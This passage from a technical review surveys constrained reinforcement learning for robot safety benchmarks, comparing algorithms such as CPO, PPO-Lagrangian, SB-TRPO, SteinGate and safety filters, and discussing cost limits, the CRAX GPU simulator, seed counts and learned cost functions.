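In 2019, the Lagrangian methods met the limit largely because they made little progress on the task. This is no longer true on the easier navigation tasks. CSPO's return of 27.1 on CarGoal is 83 percent of unconstrained PPO's return on CarGoal1 in 2023, when the best algorithm within the limit reached 57 percent. The older algorithms also perform better now, so part of the progress comes from better code and settings. In the runs by Belouadah and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on PointGoal with 92 percent of CSPO's return, and CPO, which had exceeded the limit by a wide margin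 in 2019, exceeded it by only about 2.

The same is true of Doggo, which no algorithm could train to walk within the limit in 2019. CCPO's return of 25.1 on DoggoGoal is twice CPO's 2023 return on DoggoGoal1. But CPO's return in the new experiment was 25.7, with a violation rate below 5 percent, so the new algorithm wasn't the only reason walking became easier to learn.

Progress at level 2 is harder to judge. In 2023, the only algorithm that met the limit on CarButton2 had a negative return. COX-Q's results on that task are therefore an advance, although its longer time steps may have made the task easier. None of the four papers reports a Doggo score that is clearly from level 2.

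The newer agents have fewer of the training accidents that Ray and colleagues wanted to avoid, but they all still have to learn from some. SafeDreamer stores experience from a robot acting at random before it trains its model. COX-Q can't reliably limit its exploration until its cost predictions are good, so Li and colleagues suggest combining it with a world model such as SafeDreamer's for that early period.

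## Testing with a cost limit of zero

Most of the experiments so far used a cost limit of 25, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. A robot can reach that limit in very different ways.

| Unsafe steps | Average cost | Episodes with no cost | Episodes over 25 | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 0% | 0% | 25 |
| 250 in one episode out of 10 | 25 | 90% | 10% | 250 |
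| 1,000 in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 1,000 |

All three robots meet the limit, and a standard algorithm does not favor one over another. The Lagrangian methods and CPO both use the average cost of a batch, which does not show which episodes the costs came from. Eckel and colleagues criticize limits on expected cost for this weakness.

Rare events are also easy to miss. SafePO collects 20 episodes per update, so about 60 percent of the third robot's batches would contain no bad episode. The measured cost in those batches would be zero, and a Lagrange multiplier would fall.

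The three robots are about equally bad if an unsafe step represents a minor paint scrape, but none is acceptable if it represents hitting a person. Ray and colleagues begin their 2019 paper by calling certain errors unacceptable, giving the example that robots should never injure people while exploring. The paper's cost limit of 25 doesn't express that requirement.

### Soft and hard constraints

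In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive limit suits soft constraints, such as limiting wear and tear or making a battery last through a mission. For collisions with people, they want a hard constraint, which requires the probability of any unsafe step to be zero. This is equivalent to a CMDP with d = 0, as in the room example.

They also object that a positive limit mixes up a safety requirement with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. By their estimate, agents need to incur a cost of about 17 to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on PointPush, and well below 1 on the velocity and Circle tasks. A single limit for all of them is therefore hard to justify as a safety requirement.

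The standard algorithms don't work well if we set their cost limit to zero. The average cost can never be below zero, so an ordinary Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. If it gets too high early in training, it stays too high. CPO is nearly always over the limit, so it spends much of training on recovery steps, which ignore reward.

Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this leaves CPO stuck. The agent first chooses whether to enter a second state, which is the only way to earn the reward. Once there, it can take a safe action or one that may incur a cost. The best policy is to enter and always take the safe action.

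Suppose the agent starts by choosing at random in both places, so that it enters half the time. Entering more often would raise the expected cost as long as there is any chance of the unsafe action, and the trust region prevents that chance from reaching zero. CPO therefore never enters more often than it did at the start, and its return never exceeds half the best possible return. With a positive limit, the expected cost would fall below the limit once the unsafe action became rare enough, and CPO could then enter more often.

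### SB-TRPO's update

At each update, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) estimates the largest cost reduction possible inside the trust region. It requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, β, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. In the example, it can make the unsafe action rarer without having to avoid the second state. With β at 1, the update rule is essentially the same as CPO's. Wagner and colleagues set β to 0.75.

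In practice, SB-TRPO computes the step that raises the return most and the step that lowers the cost most, then averages them, giving the cost step just enough weight to achieve the required reduction. Suppose the required reduction is 0.75, the reward step doesn't affect the cost, and the cost step lowers the cost by 1 without affecting the return. The cost step then gets a weight of 0.75, and the return rises a quarter as much as it would under TRPO.

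If reward and cost conflict, SB-TRPO's step can lower the return. In the two-dimensional example used earlier for CPO, the reward step raises the cost by 0.8 and the cost step lowers it by 1. SB-TRPO gives the cost step a weight of (0.8 + 0.75) / (0.8 + 1), or about 0.86, and the combined step lowers the cost by 0.75 and the return by 0.55. CPO's recovery step lowers the cost by 1 and the return by 0.8. The best step that lowers the cost by 0.75 would lower the return by only 0.20, but Wagner and colleagues don't compute it because the calculation can be numerically fragile for large networks.

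With exact updates and a finite number of states, the cost provably converges to the lowest achievable level, and the return converges to the best possible at that cost. The proof doesn't cover the averaged step or estimates from a batch.

### Eleven algorithms at limit zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten constrained algorithms, which they ran with SafePO's default settings except for a cost limit of zero. They chose five navigation tasks at level 2 and two velocity tasks, and trained each algorithm for 20 million steps with five seeds.

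The SB-TRPO paper reports two measures designed for hard constraints. The safety probability is the share of episodes with no unsafe step. The safe reward is the average return when every episode with an unsafe step counts as zero. The table gives safe reward, then safety probability, for SB-TRPO and four of the older algorithms.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
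|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 1.6 / 0.68 | 1.3 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.79 | −1.3 / 0.86 | 2.2 / 0.34 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.4 / 0.66 | 1.2 / 0.45 | 0.23 / 0.75 | −0.73 / 0.82 | 1.6 / 0.27 |
| PointPush2 | 0.33 / 0.79 | −0.29 / 0.59 | −0.49 / 0.78 | −1.2 / 0.77 | −0.2 / 0.66 |
| CarPush2 | 0.38 / 0.71 | −0.13 / 0.65 | −0.19 / 0.89 | −1.3 / 0.93 | 0.05 / 0.72 |
| CarCircle2 | 7.5 / 0.99 | 7.5 / 0.86 | 11 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 8.1 / 0.96 |
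| Hopper velocity | 860 / 1.0 | 510 / 0.58 | 72 / 0.6 | 880 / 1.0 | 970 / 1.0 |
| Swimmer velocity | 48 / 0.98 | 18 / 0.57 | 1.3 / 0.33 | −3.8 / 0.99 | 15 / 0.88 |

Of the eleven algorithms, only SB-TRPO had a positive safe reward on all seven tasks. CPO was often safer, but on the Goal and Push tasks it earned less reward than a robot standing still would have. On CarCircle2 and the velocity tasks, SB-TRPO almost never took an unsafe step.

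The Goal tasks are far from solved. Across all episodes, SB-TRPO's return was 2.4 on PointGoal2 and 2.1 on CarGoal2, about as much as one trip to the goal earned in the PointGoal1 example. Its average cost on PointGoal2 was 18, which would have met the usual limit of 25. But 68 percent of its episodes had no cost, so the others averaged about 56 unsafe steps each.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older algorithms, because Wagner and colleagues chose β after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, whereas the other algorithms kept the settings that SafePO uses with a limit of 25. Some of the costs also look too high, since a stricter limit should lower them. On CarGoal2, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 54 and FOCOPS 86, compared with 16.8 and 23 in the 2023 results at a limit of 25. Unsuitable settings or differences between runs probably explain part of the increase.

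Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the older algorithms with a cost limit of 15. On Swimmer, CPO's safety probability dropped from 0.99 to 0.001, evidently because the higher limit allowed the agent to speed a little in almost every episode, like the first robot in the opening table.

On PointGoal2, however, a looser limit raised the safe reward of C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, from −2.2 to 1.2, with a safety probability of 0.66. SB-TRPO did only slightly better, at 1.6 and 0.68, and the safe reward of both varied by about 0.5 between seeds. An older algorithm with a well-chosen positive limit can therefore come close to SB-TRPO on this task. But users would still have to find the right limit for each task, which is the tuning that Wagner and colleagues want to avoid.

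### Why no algorithm reached zero

No algorithm had a safety probability above 0.89 on the two Goal tasks. Zero cost is possible in these tasks, since a robot that stands still never enters a hazard. It may not always be possible in Button, where a gremlin can run into the robot. It is harder to tell how much return an agent can earn at zero cost, because random layouts sometimes put hazards across the route to the goal. The agent has to recognise from its sensors when a trip isn't worth the risk.

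The scores also come from training episodes, when the policy still adds random noise to its actions, so a robot passing close to a hazard can drift into it. Wagner and colleagues blame noisy estimates and the sparse cost signal, which gives the agent little information about near misses. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with other safeguards when the robot is in use.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

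One such safeguard is a safety filter, a separate layer that checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces unsafe ones. It can also operate during training, which SB-TRPO doesn't try to make safe. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled environment, so their method doesn't address the accidents that Ray and colleagues wanted to reduce.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter doesn't have to reduce the return an agent eventually earns, though researchers have often assumed that filters hinder learning. The proof starts from the safe set, the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall is already outside this set. A perfect filter allows every action that is certain to keep the robot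 in the safe set and replaces any other action with one of these.

If every episode starts in the safe set and the filter is perfect, three things follow:

- The robot never fails during training, whatever actions the learning algorithm proposes.
- An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter in place, provided that the proof's other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.
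- The best policy learned with the filter, and then run with the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

The third result holds because the filter removes only actions that a policy with a hard constraint couldn't use anyway. If we treat the filter as part of the environment, the agent has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward and no cost.

The difficulty is that a perfect filter has to know which states count as failure and how the robot moves, including how far it travels before it can stop. Exact methods for computing the safe set work only up to about six continuous dimensions, according to Oh and colleagues, and their two tasks had observations of 40 and 72 numbers. They therefore trained a fallback policy to keep the robot safe, along with a network that estimates how safe each state is, and built two filters from these:

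- The value-based filter uses the network's estimate to decide whether to allow an action.
- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. If the car can come to a stop without an accident, it may carry out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

The rollout filter is reliable because nothing else in these arenas moves, so a stopped car is safe forever.

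Oh and colleagues tested the filters with the Car robot in modified Goal and Circle tasks. Crossing a wall or hitting a pillar counted as a violation and ended the episode. They trained an agent under each filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, and compared it with SAC without a filter and with CPO. They used five seeds and counted violations over 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

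The agent with the rollout filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some because its network makes mistakes, but fewer than SAC or CPO. On Goal, both filtered agents earned about as much as SAC. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter learned faster and earned significantly more than the others, perhaps because it spent less time driving unsafely. CPO earned much less on both tasks in the same number of steps. When Oh and colleagues ran it for longer, it caught up on Goal but still earned less than the agent with the rollout filter on Circle.

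CPO had little chance to learn in the main comparison, because 100,000 steps allow only five updates at SafePO's usual 20,000 steps per update. The filtered agents also had a large head start, since Oh and colleagues had already trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, 20 times as long as the Goal run. The violation counts leave out any accidents during that earlier training. A team could train the fallback policy in simulation and reuse it for other tasks if the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

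The walls, pillars and goal also stayed in the same places in every episode, unlike in the standard Goal task. The experiment shows that a filter can prevent every accident when it can simulate the future accurately and has a safe state to fall back on, but not that it would work as well with unfamiliar layouts, moving obstacles or an imperfect simulator.

### Controlling the tail

A less strict alternative is to keep the limit of 25 but apply it to individual episodes, so that the agent rarely exceeds it. Methods that do this focus on the tail of the cost distribution, the small share of episodes with the highest costs. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach without predicting the worst episodes directly, which is difficult because a batch contains so few of them.

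SteinGate divides each episode's cost by the limit and counts anything above 1 as 1. It compares the resulting batch of costs with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. The batch scores worse if too many episodes reach the limit, if too few have no cost, or if the distribution of the costs in between differs too much in shape from the reference, as measured by the kernelized Stein discrepancy. If the overall score is good enough, the algorithm updates the policy to raise reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to lower cost. The updates are based on CPO's.

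Chemingui and colleagues trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with six seeds. The table shows the share of episodes in the last fifth of training that stayed within the limit, followed by the average return in those episodes. EVO fits a statistical model to the highest costs, and Saute adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observation.

| Task | SteinGate | CPO | EVO | Saute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
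| PointGoal1 | 0.987 / 9.8 | 0.258 / 19.2 | 0.988 / 3.7 | 0.563 / 14.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.998 / 12.7 | 0.257 / 22.9 | 0.997 / 3.2 | 0.575 / 17.5 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.992 / 46.2 | 0.775 / 47.2 | 0.990 / 44.3 | 0.992 / 41.3 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.997 / 16.8 | 0.578 / 18.2 | 0.995 / 15.6 | 0.998 / 14.3 |

SteinGate kept almost 99 percent of its PointGoal1 episodes within the limit, compared with about a quarter for CPO, but its return was about half of CPO's. On the Circle tasks, it lost very little return. EVO was as safe as SteinGate on the Goal tasks, but its return was much lower. EVO's released code left out several settings, so Chemingui and colleagues had to choose them, and other choices might have worked better.

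SteinGate may outperform CPO partly because it targets a lower cost. Its default reference for episodes with costs between zero and the limit averages 2/7 of the limit, or about 7, whereas CPO allows an average of up to 25. Running CPO with a limit of 7 would show how much a lower target achieves by itself, but the paper reports no such test.

SteinGate controls how often the robot exceeds the limit but not by how much, because it counts every cost above the limit as 1. An episode with 26 unsafe steps therefore has the same effect on its score as one with 1,000. Rare disasters are also hard to detect. On the Goal tasks, each batch contains 16 episodes, so a disaster that happens once in 100 episodes would be missing from about 85 percent of batches.

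### When the total cost matters

A rule that forbids every unsafe step would be wrong for some costs. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a cumulative budget as natural for fuel or total exposure, where the harm depends on the total. For limits that apply at each step, such as the force on a joint, it proposes a survival score instead. Each violation reduces the credit the agent gets for reward from that step on, as if the robot might have broken down.

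Robots with very different total costs can have nearly the same survival score. In a simplified version of the score, an episode with total cost G scores e^(−0.1G), which is 1 with no cost and nearly 0 with a cost of 250. The robot with 25 unsafe steps in every episode scores 0.08, and the one with 250 in every tenth episode scores 0.90. If the cost of the second robot's bad episodes quadrupled, its score would still be 0.90, but its average cost would rise from 25 to 100. The paper proves that the score can stay fixed while the total cost grows without bound, and it treats the Safety-Gymnasium tasks as suited to a cost budget.

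*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method penalises the agent for being likely to enter an unsafe state soon, using much the same measure of risk as CCPO. This measure ignores any unsafe steps after the first, so the method adjusts the size of the penalty according to whether the total episodic cost is above or below 25. The paper compares algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One of them, RESPO, has a cost limit of zero, but every other constrained algorithm in the comparison has a limit of 25.

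## CRAX: the 2026 rebuild for graphics processors

Wagner and colleagues needed 385 training runs of 20 million steps each, or 7.7 billion steps in total, to compare eleven algorithms at a cost limit of zero. Tomilin and colleagues found that Safety-Gymnasium simulates at most 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on a server with 72 processor cores. At those speeds, the physics simulation alone would take between four days and a month. Trying five values of one setting for every algorithm would take five times as long. Researchers often save time by running only a few seeds and keeping the default settings, but both shortcuts make the results less reliable.

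Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX (Constrained RL Accelerated with JAX) to speed up the simulation. JAX is a library that compiles Python code to run on graphics processors.

### Thousands of scenes at once

In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation and velocity tasks, an ordinary processor (CPU) computes the physics, even if a graphics processor (GPU) trains the neural network. A CPU has a few dozen fast cores that can each do different work. A GPU is slower at any single calculation but can apply the same one to thousands of sets of numbers at once, which suits a simulator that runs many copies of the same scene in step.

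CRAX uses MJX, a version of MuJoCo for GPUs, and trains on 2,048 copies of a task in parallel. Eight steps in every copy give 16,384 steps of experience, about as much as 16 full episodes. The learning algorithm runs on the same GPU, so observations and actions don't have to move between processors. *Brax* (Freeman, Frey and colleagues, 2021) had already combined simulation and learning in this way for tasks without a cost. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which describes another robot-learning framework built on MJX, reports that some walking and grasping tasks that used to take days on several machines now take minutes or hours on one GPU.

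CRAX's speed comes from running many copies of an environment in parallel. With a single scene, MJX can be ten times slower than the CPU version of MuJoCo, according to its documentation. Tomilin and colleagues compared CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few copies, but its speed soon levelled off and it ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on Humanoid velocity and about a million on Point Goal and Ant velocity, 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's best speed.

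The CRAX paper's abstract reports up to 200 times faster training, but that figure comes from a test of simulation speed, not of the time needed to train a policy. Tomilin and colleagues also estimate that their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one GPU and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. That speedup of about 26 times is near the bottom of the measured range.

### Four inherited tasks and four new ones

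CRAX has levels 1 to 3, and all of them include a cost. The first four tasks in the table come from Safety-Gymnasium, and the last four are new.

| Task | Robot in the main experiment | What carries a cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | Hazards, some of them solid | 12 hazards become 20, and the goals shrink |
| Circle | Point | Leaving the permitted area, and hazards | The area shrinks and two hazards appear |
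| Push | Point | Hazards | The goal for the block starts to move |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Exceeding a speed limit | The speed limit halves |
| Height | Humanoid | Rising above a maximum height | The maximum drops from 1.30 to 1.00 metres |
| Lift | Six-legged Spider | Touching the ground with a restricted foot | Restricted feet increase from two to four |
| Pathway | Two-legged Walker2d | Stepping on hazards, and falling | The widest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 metres to 2 |
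| Reach | Two-link arm on a fixed base | Touching hazards with any part of the arm | 4 hazards become 10 |

The new tasks test different skills from the old ones. In Height, the Humanoid has to walk in a crouch. At level 3 of Lift, the Spider may touch the ground only with its two middle feet, so it has to find a different way of walking.

In CRAX, an unsafe step can add more or less than 1 to the cost, so a cost of 25 doesn't always mean 25 unsafe steps. By default in Goal, the cost per step in a round, non-solid hazard rises from 0 at its edge to 2 at its centre, and each step of contact with a solid hazard adds 3. Episodes range from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity, so the same cost limit is stricter per step in tasks with longer episodes.

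### Seven methods and plain PPO

Tomilin and colleagues tested plain PPO and seven methods that take cost into account. Four of these have appeared before: PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version CPPO-PID, Saute and FOCOPS. The other three are:

- PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1.
- P3O, which raises its penalty by 10 percent at a time while the policy is over the limit and lowers it again afterwards.
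- CRPO, which has no penalty. It updates the policy to raise reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and to lower cost while it is not.

The experiment included neither CPO nor TRPO-Lagrangian, so it gives no evidence on how the two compare. Each method trained for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car in 2019. The cost limit was 25, and each score is an average over ten seeds.

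In the table, a win means the highest return among the methods with an average cost below 25. The percentage is the share of the eight tasks in which the method's average cost was below 25.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 win, 25% | 1 win, 12% | 0 wins, 0% | 2 wins, 12% |
| PPOCost | 0 wins, 88% | 0 wins, 38% | 1 win, 25% | 1 win, 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 wins, 88% | 0 wins, 100% | 0 wins, 100% | 2 wins, 96% |
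| CPPO-PID | 0 wins, 100% | 0 wins, 50% | 1 win, 88% | 1 win, 79% |
| Saute | 1 win, 38% | 0 wins, 25% | 0 wins, 12% | 1 win, 25% |
| P3O | 2 wins, 62% | 3 wins, 75% | 3 wins, 75% | 8 wins, 71% |
| FOCOPS | 1 win, 75% | 2 wins, 88% | 3 wins, 88% | 6 wins, 83% |
| CRPO | 1 win, 75% | 2 wins, 62% | 0 wins, 38% | 3 wins, 58% |

No method dominated. P3O had the most wins but exceeded the limit in 7 of the 24 combinations of task and level. FOCOPS did well with simple robots but badly on several walking tasks. At level 1, it earned 64.3 on Push, compared with 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian, but only 877 on Pathway, where PPO-Lagrangian earned 8,974.

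PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit only once, at 25.3. As in 2019, it often gave up most of its return to stay within the limit. At level 3, its return was 7.0 on Goal and 5.8 on Push, compared with 25.7 and 49.5 for PPO.

Some agents avoided hazards with only a small loss in performance. In one level 1 Goal episode, an agent trained with CRPO went around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for a PPO agent that drove straight through them.

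Win counts can make small differences look important. Several of these methods steer the cost toward the limit of 25, and a method that ends up at 25.1 can't win. This happened to FOCOPS on level 1 of Goal, where it had the highest return, 37.2, but PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. At level 3, CRPO exceeded the limit on five tasks, but by less than 1 on four of them.

A win can also mean very little. P3O won level 3 of Lift with a return of 0.1 because every other method within the cost limit earned 0.0. PPO's two wins came on tasks where its cost stayed below 25 even though it ignored cost, so the limit hardly mattered there.

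Comparisons between levels are less certain. FOCOPS's return rose from 37.2 on level 1 of Goal to 73.3 on level 2, even though level 2 has more hazards and smaller goals. PPO's return fell from 36.6 to 30.0. An earlier version of the paper has nearly the same scores for levels 2 and 3 but different ones for level 1, so the level 1 scores may come from newer runs with different settings.

### Learning from camera images

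Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS from 64-by-64-pixel colour images at level 1. One camera was on the robot and another filmed it from outside. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy. Even plain PPO failed, so the cost limit can't be the only difficulty.

On Goal, Push and Circle, every method had lower returns with the robot's own camera than with the usual sensor readings, and lower still with the outside camera. With the outside camera, none learned to push the block. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the limit, so they had lower returns without being reliably safe.

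Each policy received one frame at a time, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. This may partly explain why the policies failed at the walking tasks. The poor results apply to simpler agents, because the comparison left out agents that learn a world model. One of these, SafeDreamer, had kept costs close to zero on some Safety-Gymnasium tasks when working from images.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

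Researchers have known for years that results from a few random seeds can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) splits ten runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah, all with identical settings, into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differ so much that they look like results from two different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper it reviewed, including work by the same researchers, used five seeds or fewer.

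Tomilin and colleagues were able to measure the problem directly. They trained every method with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks and calculated how the 95 percent confidence interval around the average score narrowed as they added seeds. With two seeds, the interval extended about 90 percent of the average in each direction, compared with 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. They considered further gains small and used ten seeds in their main experiment. On the hardest tasks, the interval still extended about 30 percent in each direction with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

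An interval can be narrow by chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds. This is compatible with the CRAX result, because the number of seeds needed depends on how close the algorithms are in performance. An interval of 22 percent with five seeds implies that single runs typically differ from the average by about 18 percent. With that much noise, detecting a 20 percent difference between two algorithms four times out of five takes about 13 seeds per algorithm, and detecting a 5 percent difference takes about 200.

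The CRAX study suggests that rankings on single tasks are weak evidence when they are based on three seeds, as in the comparison Ray and colleagues published in 2019. With an interval of plus or minus 40 percent, a return of 10 could be anything from 6 to 14, and a return of 14 anything from about 8 to 20. Averages over many tasks are more reliable because much of the noise cancels out, so Ray and colleagues' main finding about CPO and the Lagrangian methods probably stands. The intervals may differ in Safety Gym, which had different tasks and much shorter training.

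### Settings and head starts

Running more seeds doesn't correct for settings that favour one algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues took most of their settings from Brax, whose developers had tuned them for running robots without a cost limit. They then varied one setting at a time on Goal, Push and Reach. The costs of PPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID and FOCOPS mostly stayed close to the limit, but returns varied widely.

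PPO's clipping range, which limits how far one update can change the policy, had the largest effect on Push. Narrowing it from the main experiment's 0.7 to 1.3 down to 0.9 to 1.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25.3 to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. CPPO-PID and P3O improved to about the same level, and all three overtook FOCOPS, which had won that task. These tests used only three seeds, but typical noise can't explain a threefold increase. FOCOPS's lead in the main experiment therefore seems to depend on the other methods' settings.

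Tomilin and colleagues also tested whether earlier training could help an agent learn tasks that are hard to learn from scratch. They tried a curriculum, in which an agent practises on easier tasks before harder ones, much as Ray and colleagues had suggested in 2019. They also tried safety transfer, which carries learned safe behaviour over to a new setting. Both helped on some of the hardest tasks.

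### The Ant velocity check

Tomilin and colleagues tested whether agents learn the same way in CRAX as in Safety-Gymnasium, since a faster simulator is less useful if they don't. They used the Ant velocity task because the robot's body and its speed limit of 2.62 are the same in both suites. They trained PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX with their own code and in Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe's, using ten seeds and 2 million steps. For this test, they set CRAX's episodes to 1,000 steps and turned off its reward scaling.

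Both versions reached a return of about 3,000, with costs that fluctuated around the limit of 25. CRAX took about 1 million steps to reach this level, compared with about 1.9 million for Safety-Gymnasium, and overshot the cost limit less. The two simulators handle contact with the ground differently, and the two versions of PPO-Lagrangian had different networks and settings, so the test can't show which of these differences caused the gap. The similar final results are some evidence that the velocity tasks match, but they don't show that the navigation tasks do.

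Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made CRAX's navigation tasks harder than Safety-Gymnasium's because agents in CRAX can train for much longer. Point Goal and Point Push have more goals, denser hazards of several shapes and sizes, and a wall around the arena. Because the tasks differ, PPO-Lagrangian's higher score in CRAX doesn't mean that it performed better there. It scored 34.3 on level 1 of Goal in CRAX and 21.8 on PointGoal when Belouadah and colleagues ran it in Safety-Gymnasium.

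## How the suites shaped research on constrained reinforcement learning

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym partly to persuade other researchers to define safety by constraints, and much of their 2019 paper argues for this approach. Many researchers have since adopted it, and some have tested the claims behind it.

### The argument against a fixed penalty

Safety engineers identify the circumstances that lead to harm and keep a system away from them. Ray and colleagues regarded this practice as already a form of constraint, and argued that designers should specify the constraint separately from the task. Subtracting a penalty from the reward combines the safety requirement with the task, and designers can't work out the right penalty from the requirement before training.

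OpenAI used the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip pays 10 and the car can spend the day in three ways. It can drive recklessly, completing 30 trips with 3 collisions on average. It can drive carefully, completing 20 trips with 0.2 collisions on average, or it can stay parked.

Suppose a car earns 300 a day with 3 collisions if it drives recklessly, 200 with 0.2 collisions if it drives carefully, and nothing if it stays parked. With a fine of 20 per collision, reckless driving nets 240 and careful driving nets 196, so the car learns to drive recklessly. With a fine of 1,100, reckless driving loses 3,000 and careful driving loses 20, so the car stays parked. Any fine between about 36 and 1,000 produces careful driving, but that range depends on the pay. If the pay doubles, a fine of 50 no longer prevents reckless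 driving. A limit of 0.5 collisions per day produces careful driving at either rate of pay.

A penalty also sets no level at which the car is safe enough. With a penalty of 500, the car would give up as many as 10 trips a day to eliminate its last 0.2 collisions, whereas under a limit of 0.5 it would have no reason to give up any, because it is already below the limit. Ray and colleagues thought most safety requirements had a threshold like this, which was their main reason for preferring constraints to methods that balance several objectives.

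Another objection to a fixed penalty was that it does nothing to keep the agent safe during training. Constraints do not guarantee safety during training either, because the usual Lagrangian method starts with a small penalty and raises it only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

Ray and colleagues also considered defining safety as reversibility, so that an agent is safe if it can always undo its mistakes. They accepted this as a rule of thumb for some robots but rejected it as a general definition, because it forbids good irreversible actions, such as gluing two parts together, as well as bad ones. The definition would also fail in Safety Gym, where a robot can drive into a hazard and back out, so the definition would count entering one as safe.

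### Who writes the cost function?

Ray and colleagues raised the objection that their own proposal might only move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function. Alignment is the problem of getting an agent to do what its users intend, and a badly written reward can produce harmful behaviour. A constrained agent also needs a cost function, which someone has to write. In PointGoal1, for example, the cost function assigns no cost to hitting the vase. If a designer had left out that cost by mistake, an agent could smash the vase in every episode and still count as safe.

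"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Safety Gym, argued that an agent can learn a cost from people, just as it can learn a reward. It also conjectured that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do would make safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling one product helps little with another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. The paper did not test this conjecture.

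"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced Safety Gym, proposed three directions for research: better algorithms for the suite, safe transfer between tasks, and constraints learned from human data. The first produced results soonest. Achiam describes finding the limits of CPO on Safety Gym and turning to PID control as a result. Later algorithms, including SafeDreamer, do much better on the easier tasks, but the crowded ones remain hard. The other two directions are directly relevant to the reply to critics.

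### Learning a cost from labels

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) trained agents that had no access to the true cost. An evaluator watches some of the agent's episodes, divides each into segments and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The method gives every step its segment's label and trains a network to predict these labels. It then assigns a cost of 1 to any step that the network predicts is more likely unsafe than safe, and trains the agent on that cost with PPO-Lagrangian.

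Long segments reduce the evaluator's work but make the learned cost too strict. Suppose the robot passes a harmless spot in 100 labelled episodes, and 60 of those episodes contain an unsafe step somewhere else. If each episode is one segment, the spot gets 60 unsafe labels and 40 safe ones, so the network learns it is dangerous. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, their method can err only by treating safe states as unsafe. An agent that meets the limit on the learned cost therefore also meets it on the true cost. The proof assumes the labels are correct and cover every state.

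On the Goal and Push tasks, the evaluator had to label every step because the robot passes obstacles too quickly for labels on longer segments to work. The table lists return, then cost.

| Task | Cost limit | Known cost, best run | Learned cost, average of six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 40 | 26.2 / 34.2 | 24.7 / 35.1 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 27.4 / 41.7 | 24.3 / 41.3 |
| Point Push | 35 | 6.0 / 26.1 | 2.7 / 30.5 |
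| Car Push | 35 | 3.1 / 20.5 | 1.5 / 27.7 |

On the Goal tasks, the agents with a learned cost did nearly as well as the best agent with the true cost. On the Push tasks, they earned about half as much return, although comparing an average with a best run exaggerates the gap. On Point Circle, where each label covered a whole episode, the agents earned 80 percent of the best run's return.

However, the evaluator was a script that used the true cost, so its feedback was free of human error and fatigue. A person would have to make 1,000 judgements to label one 1,000-step episode of Goal. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisier and recommend testing with people. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses recordings of people driving the robots by keyboard in four Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

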